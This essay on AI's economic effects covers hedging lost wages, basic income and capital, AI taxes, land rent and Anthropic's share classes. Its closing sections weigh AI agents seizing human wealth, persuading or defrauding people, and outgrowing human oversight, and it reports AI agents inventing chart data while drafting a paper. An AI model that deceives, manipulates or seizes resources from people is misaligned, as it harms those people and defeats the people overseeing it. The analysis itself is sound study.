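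| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, 20% extinction risk | Other shares, 20% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk narrows the gap because nobody collects dividends after extinction.

The protection is expensive. With a 1% chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without a singularity, compared with 9.7% for other shares. In the year of a singularity, AI shares return roughly 150% and other shares about 32%. Averaged over both kinds of year, AI shares return more than 2.5 percentage points a year less than other shares. If households could also buy the private shares, and so maintain their portion of total consumption, AI shares would cost only about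 4% more than others relative to their dividends.

The evidence for such a premium is only suggestive. The NASDAQ, an index with many AI and technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But Chen notes that the NASDAQ is much broader than AI and that part of the difference reflects growing profits. The model also underestimates share prices. Lustig and colleagues found that US shares in general were worth 26 times their dividends, a level the model reaches only for AI shares and only with a 1% chance of a singularity.

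AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of Chen's paper. Chen supplied a short outline and 25 tests, and other agents checked each draft against the tests. These agents caught a chart based on invented data but missed a mistake in Proposition 3, which states that very cautious households will pay to block AI development that would make society richer overall. Chen says in a preface that the proposition holds only without extinction risk. In the model, extinction has a value of zero and any level of consumption has a negative value, so extinction counts as an improvement.

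One of the paper's examples still works with extinction left out. When AI arrives, it has a 70% chance of more than doubling a household's consumption and a 30% chance of cutting it by a quarter. A household with γ = 10 would rather give up 1% of its consumption forever than take that gamble, but it would welcome AI if it could insure against the bad outcome. Some opposition to AI may therefore come from people who expect it to do more good than harm but have no protection if it harms them.

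### Why the hedge covers so little

If the household with $50,000 in savings held only AI shares and they returned about 150%, it would gain about $76,000, but it stood to lose $585,000 of human wealth. Even a very successful investment does not help much when savings are so small compared with future wages.

Young workers have the most human wealth and the fewest shares. Gioino (2026) reports in *AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans* that baby boomers make up about 20% of the US population and own 54% of US shares. Generation Z is about as numerous but has $6 trillion in wealth of all kinds, compared with more than $85 trillion for baby boomers. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for ownership of public shares in the United States and expect income from AI to be even more concentrated.

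Many exposed workers cannot simply save more. In Bayraktar's model, the households that lose wages to automation are close to their borrowing limit, so they spend most of any extra dollar they receive. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that fear of losing a job to AI rose sharply among US household heads between December 2024 and December 2025. Workers with this fear tended to expect to save less, although theory predicts that they would save more as a precaution. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations about Saving* adds that men and workers over 45 were especially likely to expect to save less, and that the link was stronger among workers who had trouble affording everyday costs.

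Staff at AI companies have plenty of shares, but their salary, bonus, career and shares may all depend on the same company. The shares protect them if AI succeeds so well that it automates their work, but if the boom ends or a rival wins, they can lose their job and their savings together. One financial adviser told Gioino that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic worry about a winner-takes-all outcome. The adviser said people who joined late feel this most, because early employees have sometimes seen their shares rise twentyfold.

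Anyone with an ordinary index fund already has a large bet on AI. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* observes that people are now exposed to AI risk through both their portfolios and their human capital, and that the two exposures may partly offset each other. It half-jokingly suggests buying a lot of Nvidia shares while preparing for a career that does not depend on AI. That would be sensible for someone who can afford the shares.

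Workers also can't easily tell which shares would protect them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how companies' share prices moved with an AI factor between March 2024 and March 2026, and maps the results to 109 groups of occupations. When the factor rose, shares in employers of installation and maintenance workers tended to rise, and shares in employers of scientists and healthcare workers tended to fall. But an employer's shares can rise either because AI makes its workers more productive or because the company will soon need fewer of them, and workers need a hedge only in the second case.

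### Do threatened workers buy shares?

*Government Investment Stimulus and Household Balance Sheet Externalities* finds that workers put less of their liquid wealth in stocks when machines become a greater threat to their jobs, whereas hedging would mean putting in more. It studies Section 179, a US tax rule that lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately, up to a limit. A higher limit makes it cheaper to replace routine work with machines. When the limit rose by $100,000, workers in routine jobs cut the share of their liquid wealth in stocks by 0.74 percentage points in the next year and by 1.4 points over three years. The average share was about 15%, so the three-year cut was about 9% of the average.

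In *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences*, Meeuwis (2020) used data on millions of American retirement investors and found that they moved more of their portfolios into shares after a lasting rise in income. Meeuwis concludes that people tolerate more risk as they get richer. If so, a worker whose human wealth falls would become more cautious and sell shares just when hedging would require holding them.

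This caution is reasonable, because most shares fall in recessions, when workers also lose jobs, and a general stock fund protects against automation only if automation benefits companies as a whole. A 2026 Cambridge working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, studies the same problem for AI. The older evidence comes from machines that replaced routine work, and people may respond differently to AI because its makers' share prices are in the news every day.

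Workers can also change their skills instead of their portfolio. *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Palazzo, 2026) models people who choose a training path without knowing how AI will affect it. Fewer people choose the most uncertain path, which reduces employment there by up to 7%, and the shortage raises expected wages for those who take the risk. Choosing a less uncertain path is a kind of insurance, but people can only use it before they train, and it fails if AI affects every occupation.

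### Selling part of future pay

A worker without savings could sell a share of their future income. Under a human capital contract, also called an income-sharing agreement, an investor pays the worker a sum now and receives a fixed percentage of the worker's income for a set number of years. The payments fall if the worker's income falls.

Suppose the household sells 10% of its future pay for $99,000 before it learns about AI. If the bad news then comes, the household keeps the $99,000, and the investor bears $58,500 of the $585,000 loss. If the household waits until after the news, the same 10% sells for only $40,500.

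Such contracts have mostly failed when investors offered them to students. Yale University tried a version in the 1970s and eventually abandoned it. People who expected low pay were the most eager to sign, and those who had signed had less reason to seek high pay.

AI would make the first problem worse if workers knew more than investors about how easily AI could do their jobs. Suppose half the workers in an occupation are safe and half will lose their work in ten years, and investors cannot tell them apart. A fair average price for 10% of their future pay is $69,750. Workers who know they are safe would lose $29,250 by accepting it, so many would refuse. Investors would then lower the price, more safe workers would leave, and the price could fall to $40,500, with only threatened workers still selling. That price would be fair for what those workers could still expect to earn, but it would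 not insure them against losing the rest.

A contract could instead pay out when average pay in an occupation falls. One worker cannot change that average by working less, and investors can study it as well as workers can. The natural sellers are people who own AI companies, because they will be rich when the payments fall due. In the earlier example, such investors valued a dollar paid after an AI takeover at $0.07, while a threatened worker would pay $0.30, so both would gain from any price in between. The contract still has to specify the right event decades in advance, and the seller must be able to pay when millions of workers claim at once.

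Future workers cannot sign any of these contracts, so private markets leave their loss of 441 uncovered.

### Public claims as replacement wealth

A government could give people a new claim worth 972, the value of the wages they may lose. In the example economy, a payment of about 39 a year, starting now and growing at 2%, is worth 39 / 0.04, or roughly 972. A payment that begins only when wages stop is worth the same if it starts at 70 a year, measured at the economy's present size, and then grows at 2%.

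The two claims have the same value, but the second fits the problem much better. If payments of 39 started now, people would receive 109 from wages and transfers, while the whole economy consumes only 90. Owners of capital have just 20 a year to spend, so the recipients would have to lend much of the money back. If AI agents captured labour income next year, a family that had not saved its payments would have only 39 to replace its 70 in wages.

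In the example, owners of capital and AI receive 100 a year after wear and tear once capture has happened. A 70% tax on that income would pay for the full 70. Owners would keep 30, reinvest 10 and spend 20, as before. If AI doubled output when it arrived, a 35% tax would be enough.

Chen uses this reasoning to argue that very fast growth makes even wasteful transfers worthwhile. In one example, a singularity multiplies total consumption by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of its old level, so the household consumes half as much as before. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption raises the household's consumption to 3.5 times its old level, even with about a quarter of the revenue lost to waste. In the milder baseline, the same tax turns a 25% loss into a gain of about 5%. The calculation assumes that the owners neither leave nor hide their income.

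### Who owns the claim and what it is tied to

A universal basic income pays everyone the same sum without conditions, and a tax on capital or AI services can fund it. Growiec and colleagues compare such policies with universal basic capital, which gives every citizen an equity stake. They conclude that the most promising policies are basic capital and a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and grows with capital income.

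| Policy | Who owns the capital | What the payment follows | Can recipients sell the claim? | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income from general taxes | Present owners | Whatever the law sets | No | A new law or budget |
| Basic income from a capital tax | Present owners | Capital income, if the law ties them together | No | A new law, or owners who avoid the tax |
| Basic income from a tax on AI services | Present owners | Sales or use of AI | No | A new law, or falling AI prices |
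| Universal basic capital | Everyone, directly or through a fund | Profits | Yes, unless the law forbids it | Confiscation, or sale by the holder |

Linking payments to economic growth makes them much more valuable. Suppose wages have just stopped and people receive 70 a year. If the payment grows with the economy, it is worth 1,750. If it stays at 70 forever, it is worth 70 / 0.06, or 1,167. If AI also raises growth to 10% and the interest rate to 14%, the growing payment is still worth 1,750, but the flat one is worth only 500. Tying payments to consumer prices would protect their purchasing power but leave recipients further behind owners every year.

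Basic capital needs no such rule, because the stake grows with company profits. It also gives a hedge to people who cannot afford to buy one. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares pay little, but people still have their wages.

An ordinary gift of shares to everyone alive would miss future workers, because present holders could sell the shares and spend the money before the next generation arrived. Growiec and colleagues therefore want individual stakes that people can neither sell nor accumulate. If each stake ended at death and the state gave an equal one to each newcomer, a claim on the full 972 would be worth 531 to living workers and 441 to future workers, matching what each group lost.

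The ban on sales would stop a family in an emergency from turning its largest asset into cash, and someone who works at an AI company from swapping the stake for something safer. Courts would also have to refuse to enforce private deals that sign away future dividends.

In principle, a 100% tax on capital income, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, gives people the same income as equal ownership of all capital. But taxed owners who keep legal control have a strong reason to hide income or move it abroad, whereas people who own the shares have reason to want high profits.

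### Is a tax on AI services enough?

Several American proposals from 2026 would tax AI use directly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* lists a charge on each token proposed by the investor Mark Cuban, a 10% surcharge proposed by Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo, and a 3% levy on revenue floated by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A token is a small piece of text that a model processes. If AI companies in the example economy collected all 70 of the captured wages as revenue, a 3% levy would raise 2.1.

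A fixed charge per token becomes a larger share of the price as token prices fall. Prices per token have been falling by a factor of about 200 a year, according to Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan. At that rate, a charge equal to 10% of today's price would be 20 times the new price after a year. Providers also decide how to split text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. A charge set as a percentage of revenue avoids both problems.

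A token tax on AI services, even a well-designed one, could reduce inequality for a while but would end up raising almost nothing if computers, robots and other physical capital eventually receive all income, as Growiec and colleagues expect. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes instead that owners of AI software keep their pricing power and collect about an eighth of output, and it also considers cases in which they collect a quarter or even half. The choice of tax therefore depends on competition. A government should tax the hardware or own part of it if many companies offer equally good models, but software income is the larger source of revenue if a few companies control the only models worth using.

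Taxes on land or energy are harder to avoid, because nobody can move land abroad and meters already record electricity use. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, far short of the 70 needed here. A consumption tax could raise more during the transition. But it would not tax output that AI systems use for anything other than human consumption, so it would work worst if AI agents keep what they earn.

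Another proposal is to sell tradable permits to build computers and robots, and to pay the revenue out as a citizens' dividend. Companies would have to pay before building, which would make the charge hard to avoid.

### Property reserved for people

Korinek suggests a "human reservation", meaning property rights that only humans could hold, alongside a regular subsistence income and efforts to steer technology. The reason is that machines could outbid people for resources that nobody can produce, such as land and energy, in which case a cash income may not buy people enough to live on.

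If the law reserved some farmland and power stations for people, they could use the output themselves or rent the assets to AI companies. They would collect higher rents as AI companies grew richer, and patient AI agents could not gradually buy the assets. A money payment, even one that rises with consumer prices, may arrive too late or follow the wrong prices if energy suddenly becomes scarce.

Korinek only sketches the idea, and the details matter. A reservation would be little different from a sale if anyone could rent out the land permanently, but banning rentals altogether could leave valuable land idle. The reservation would also protect only current landowners unless the state divided the property or its income among everyone.

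### Capital flight, incentives and political durability

Owners can move capital to countries that tax it less. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, people avoid part of a wealth tax by declaring less wealth, and aim to move another 2% of their shares offshore for each percentage point of tax. Growiec and colleagues expect that basic income and basic capital would work better if countries coordinated them. They also mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country, since a company that moves its headquarters would still want to sell to customers there.

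Most countries also face the problem that foreigners own the AI. If a British company replaces £70 million of wages with AI from an American supplier that charges the same amount, its profit does not change. A tax on its profits therefore collects nothing extra, and the government loses the tax on the wages. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that a country in this position has to tax the payment to the foreign supplier, either as revenue from local customers or as a licence fee leaving the country. Otherwise, foreigners end up owning about 70% of the capital stock in the paper's main scenario. A wealth tax on the country's residents cannot reach these owners.

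Replacing lost human wealth can also discourage investment in AI. In the example economy, paying back all 70 leaves AI's owners with no gain from capturing wages, so investors who expect this would fund AI only for the extra output it brings. Basic capital has the same problem, because founders who expect to hand over half their shares will treat that as a 50% tax on success. An unexpected transfer of existing shares would do less damage, but governments could surprise investors only once, because investors would then expect further transfers.

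The effects on recipients look less serious. Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally found only small reductions in work. Most trials were temporary, and people may behave differently if payments last for life. Any drop in work matters less when payments start after wages stop, because recipients then have little paid work to give up.

No country has a permanent universal basic income, so we can only guess how long one would last. Growiec and colleagues predict that owners of capital will lobby for payments to grow more slowly than their own income. If payments grew by 1% a year instead of 2%, people would barely notice at first, but after 50 years the yearly payment would be 39% smaller than promised. This slower growth would reduce the value of the claim from 1,750 to 1,400. A 2% yearly chance that a government cancels the programme would reduce it more,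 from 1,750 to 1,167.

Shares held in people's own names are probably harder to take away than payments from the government budget, because shareholders would notice a confiscation at once and can go to court. That advantage lasts only as long as the courts and the state enforce property rights.

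## What a smaller share of wealth means for human economic power

Owning wealth is only one kind of economic power. If AI agents save more than people do and people's share of wealth falls, four things could change, though not necessarily together.

| Kind of power | What it is | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | The goods and services people can use | Quantities, such as living space or medical care |
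| Share of spending | The part of the economy's output that serves people's aims | People's share of wealth |
| Control over firms | The ability to decide what companies do | Votes, board seats and who runs the company day to day |
| Leverage from work | What others would lose if people stopped working | How hard workers are to replace |

People's share of wealth measures their share of spending, averaged over all future years with distant years counting for less. It does not measure how much they consume. If AI agents keep all captured wages in the example economy, people can afford 20 of the 90 consumed each year, or 22%. If AI also made the economy five times as large, the same 22% would be 100 a year, more than people consumed when they owned everything.

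The labour-claim share is a poor measure of leverage. In the example economy, news of a 5% yearly chance of capture cuts human wealth by 56%, but a general strike the next day would stop as much production as before. Workers can also lose their leverage while keeping some human wealth. In Restrepo's economy, an accountant still earns $50 an hour after AI can do her job, because the compute to replace her costs the same, but her employer loses nothing if she leaves.

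### Plentiful goods and scarce land

A smaller share of wealth does little harm where production can keep growing. If people used to get all the shoes a factory made and now get 22% of ten times as many, they have more than twice as many shoes as before. But the supply of land does not grow with the economy, so if people can afford only 22% of it, they have less than when they held it all, however rich the economy becomes.

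Automation does not always make land more expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can use directly or turn into the automated good. The total rent on land is

rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX).

M is the amount of the general resource, X is the quantity of the automated good, and q is the amount of the resource each unit of the good uses. β and γ are the weights buyers place on land and on direct use of the resource. Preferences for both are logarithmic, so buyers always spend β/γ times as much on land as on the resource they use directly. Rent therefore rises only if the automated good uses less of the resource in total.

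Suppose M is 100, the two weights are equal, and the automated good uses up 40. Land rent is then 60. Now automation cuts the cost of each unit by 90%:

| Quantity that buyers now want | Resource used up | Land rent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 16 | 84 |
| 10 times as much | 40 | 60 |
| 15 times as much | 60 | 40 |

If all buyers are alike, rent rises when doubling consumption of automated goods more than halves the value of an extra unit. If preferences are logarithmic for these goods too, rent stays the same.

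Song also derives who gets the land. Once buyers have the automated goods they want, each buyer's share of the land is

(1 − δ) × share of other purchasing power + δ × share of land owned,

where δ = β/(β + γ), or one half if the weights are equal. Suppose people have 10% of other purchasing power. If they own 10% of the land, they can afford to use 10% of it. If they own 90% of the land, they can afford to use half, because the rents they collect help them to outbid others. People who expect to fall behind in general wealth therefore have a good reason to hold on to land.

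The formula assumes that AI agents want land as much as people do. If people account for 10% of all spending on things other than automated goods, and put half of that into land while AI agents put in a tenth of theirs, people get 5/(5 + 9), or 36%, of the land. AI agents may want little land for its own sake but a great deal for solar panels and data centres. Song's model leaves out this demand, as well as new construction, which would make living space less scarce.

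Owning computers gives less reliable protection than owning land. In one of Song's simulations, the stock of computers is fixed but AI makes better and better use of it, and the rent on computers falls from 64 to almost nothing. Rent stays high only if computers limit how much the economy can produce.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a family with an income of 20 might spend 5 on land and energy that it cannot live without. If demand from AI agents raises those prices fivefold, the same land and energy will cost 25, which is more than the family's entire income.

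A family that owns the land and power supply it needs cannot be outbid in this way, because it can refuse to sell. But it could still lose them to taxes. If the value of its land rises tenfold, a 1% tax on that value also rises tenfold, even though the land produces no more food than before.

Kulveit and colleagues add that as people's share of spending shrinks, markets might stop supplying goods that only people need. A small share would not cause this by itself, because companies will serve even a relatively tiny market if it covers their costs. Supply would fail only if people's actual spending fell or the inputs became much more expensive.

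### Can an index of income measure power?

Two attempts to reduce human economic power to a formula show how easily such an index can mislead. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines it as the fraction of all pay for work that goes to people:

power = human pay / (human pay + AI pay).

Stiefenhofer assumes that as AI does more of the work, the human wage falls exponentially at a rate λ and the AI wage rises towards a ceiling. If that ceiling equals the original human wage and AI does half the work, human power is 61% when λ is 1 and 8% when λ is 5, but nobody has measured λ.

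The paper assumes the decline rather than deriving it from its own model of production. That model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input always receives a fixed fraction of income, so people's fraction of pay would stay the same however many AI workers there were.

The index is a worse measure of human power when AI is cheap, and Stiefenhofer expects the AI wage to approach zero. If the AI wage can reach at most 1% of the original human wage, λ is 5 and AI does half the work, the index puts human power at 90%, even though human wages have fallen by 92%. When AI does all the work, people earn nothing and the formula gives exactly zero, but the paper mistakenly leaves out the amount of human work and gets a figure that is near zero only if λ is large. With λ = 1, the paper's figure would be 37%.

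The index also ignores income from capital. If pension funds owned every AI system and people did no paid work, the index would be zero even though people received all the income.

*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) uses a broader measure, the fraction of all income that goes to AI labour and AI-owned capital. With a Cobb-Douglas function, this fraction is also fixed. If AI labour receives 20% of income and AI-owned capital receives 10%, the fraction is 30% whether there are a thousand AI workers or a billion. The paper then rescales the fraction to run from zero to one, but defines its minimum and maximum as the same limit, so the formula divides zero by zero.

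Other production functions, including one that Stiefenhofer considers, allow the fraction to change. But the index still counts an AI worker's pay as AI power, even when a human shareholder collects it. Growiec and colleagues' formula for human income avoids this problem by accounting for ownership, but it measures only income, not control.

### Shares without control

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows how far ownership and control can separate. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains, the October 2026 filing sets out five classes of stock. Four of them illustrate the separation:

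| Class | Holder | Claim on the company's wealth | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | At most 49.9% of votes, however many shares exist |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of votes on almost everything |
| T | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |

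An investor could buy every Class A share and still be outvoted. The filing warns buyers that their votes will rarely change a result. The co-founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. They would still have the Class F vote, which ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders, together with employees, can also overrule the trust.

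Investors do not seem to lose money by giving up control. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This does not prove that weak shareholders are good for profits, since the most promising companies are best able to insist that investors give up control.

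In wealth accounts, people own all of Anthropic. But a pensioner whose fund holds Class A shares has a claim on the company's profits and almost no influence over what it builds. A similar structure could separate human ownership from human control entirely. If an AI system held a controlling voting share with no claim on profits, it would run the company even though AI-owned wealth would be zero.

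The same device could work in people's favour. A public body could hold the controlling vote in companies that AI agents own, which would let people keep control with almost no wealth. But a vote gives little control to a holder who cannot follow what the company does. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely. They also expect companies that insist on human oversight to lose to competitors that don't.

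### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, choosing what to buy, striking or boycotting. These institutions also cannot function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every large society has had it.

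States are the clearest example because they have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly's view that this need helped make states more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

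If AI systems supply the revenue, the soldiers and the officials, these reasons disappear. In the example economy, a 30% tax on all income raises 30 a year, of which 21 comes from wages before full capture and none afterwards. A government could then neglect most of its citizens without losing any revenue.

Changes in one institution can speed up changes in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier for them to automate more and become richer. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a plot by AI systems. It could happen even if people legally owned every machine, because it depends on how much human work is needed, not on people's share of wealth.

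The argument gives a good reason why institutions might care less about people, but it does not show how quickly they would change. Some oil-rich monarchies fit it well, since they live mainly on oil revenue and give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway also has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still needs its workers. No democracy has yet lost most human work, so nobody knows whether elections alone would be enough to keep institutions caring about people.

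If the argument is right, people are in the best position to bargain for ownership or guaranteed payments before AI replaces them. Falling human wealth would be an early warning, because it drops as soon as people expect to lose their wages, while their bargaining power lasts until the wages stop. But neither household wealth statistics nor the labour share would show this drop.

### Would AI agents respect human property?

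If people no longer work, owning capital would protect them only as long as their property rights last. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit notes that most economic models assume property is secure. In practice, a property right is often an entry in a database run by a state or company, and it has value because the state is able and willing to enforce it.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI agents would have their own reasons to preserve the system of property rights. Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because seizing one group's property would make everyone else's less secure and wreck the economy. AI agents with property would face the same danger if they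 robbed people, even people who lived entirely off their investments.

A rough calculation shows when the risk to their own property would deter AI agents from seizing human wealth. Suppose people own 10 of every 100 units of wealth and agents own the other 90. Seizing everything would give the agents all 100, but if each agent then faced a 1% yearly chance of losing its own property, that wealth would be worth a fifth less at the example economy's rates, or 80 units. Seizure would leave the agents worse off if it created a yearly risk of more than about 0.4%. If people owned 57% of wealth, the risk would have to be more than 5.3%. People with a small share could therefore be safer from seizure than people with a large one, because there is less to take.

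The risk of being robbed next would not deter AI agents if they all trusted each other to rob only humans. They would then gain from taking even a small amount. Alaska's safety is also easy to explain, because dividing its wealth among all Americans would bring each of them only about $3,000, and Alaskans have senators, relatives in other states and work that other people need.

Assadi accepts that the protection would fail if one AI system became far more powerful than everyone else, since it would have nobody to fear. Assadi puts the chance of runaway software improvement that could produce such a system at 5–10%. AI agents that could coordinate almost perfectly would also have little use for property rights among themselves. Assadi worries most about the historical parallel of Tasmania, where British settlers in the 19th century took everything from people who had much simpler technology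 and no authorities to negotiate with. Assadi therefore expects people to be safer if many different AI systems join the existing economy gradually.

AI agents might also take part of what people own without threatening property rights in general, as Filan (2026) suggests to Assadi in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. For example, a yearly 2% tax on the wealth of everyone who does no work would not threaten AI agents that work, but after about 35 years it would leave people who don't work with half the wealth they would otherwise have had.

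**Protection through trade.** In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib give a different reason for AI property rights. They use game theory to argue that, under present law, people and advanced AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, the two sides could start with small trades and come to value peace because it would let them keep trading.

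This protection weakens as people have less to sell. Suppose an attack would bring AI agents a single gain worth 15, while trade with people brings them 1 a year. At a 4% discount rate, future trade is worth 25, more than the gain from attacking. If trade brings only 0.5 a year, it is worth 12.5, less than the gain from attacking. In an online discussion titled *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods, whereas Assadi's argument does not need people to produce anything.

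*Give AIs a stake in the future* suggests that politics could protect people in an AI economy as it protects retired Americans. Workers who earn six figures pay roughly 20% of their income to support the old, mostly because paying is easier than emigrating or breaking the law. AI agents might pay taxes for the same reason if the rate was bearable. A reader replied that groups almost never keep political power after losing all economic power, citing the European aristocracy.

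The reply is stronger than the comparison with pensioners. Pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to be old one day, whereas AI agents will never become retired humans. However, the example of the aristocracy is not entirely gloomy, because many noble families stayed rich long after they stopped running their countries. Their consumption rose even as they lost their share of spending and their control.

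**Persuasion and fraud.** AI systems could also persuade or trick people into giving up their wealth. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with parents, who know more than the child and can easily change what the child wants. An AI system could talk people into bad investments, or into political views that favour AI owners, without breaking any property law. Children have special legal protection against adults who exploit them, and Kulveit suggests that adults may come to need something similar. Such protection would help people keep more of their wealth but limit their freedom to use it.

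### Is a smaller human share bad in itself?

Some people think AI systems may deserve to own what they earn. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that for a typical adult, the freedom to choose work, earn income and own property may matter more to a good life than any other right. It describes AI systems' current legal status as functionally equivalent to slavery. On this view, a fall in the human share of wealth could be a sign of justice, much as former slaveholders' share falls when freed people keep their wages.

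The comparison depends on whether AI systems have interests, which nobody knows. If they have none, the machine-only economy that Korinek described would use all its output without benefiting anyone. Even if they do have interests, a right to decent treatment does not imply a right to accumulate wealth without limit. Human owners have no such right either, since governments tax them.

Supporters of AI ownership also compare AI systems to children, who take over the world from their parents without anyone calling it a disaster. Everyone alive today will own nothing in 150 years in any case, so the objection has to be about who the new owners are, not about present owners losing their place. AI systems may not care about anything people value, whereas parents usually have decades to pass their values on to their children. Kulveit and colleagues side with the objectors. They would regard people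 losing the ability to direct resources to their own ends as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life fell.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a more practical case for letting AI systems own their labour, as insurance in case they do not share people's aims. Ownership gives such systems less reason to deceive or fight people. If the systems do share people's aims, people lose little, because the systems can give the income back.

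The insurance could be expensive in the cases between these two. AI agents that obeyed every law but kept their money would never attack anyone, but once they had captured all labour income in the example economy, they would still reduce people's consumption from 90 a year to 20. Selfish agents would also gain wealth relative to generous ones.

Assadi's argument helps to explain why property rights for AI systems would be hard to withdraw. Once AI agents owned a large part of the economy, taking their property would make every other owner fear losing theirs. This is a reason to start with small rights. The law could let an AI system refuse some kinds of work, or hold a limited sum for its own purposes, long before it allowed unlimited saving.
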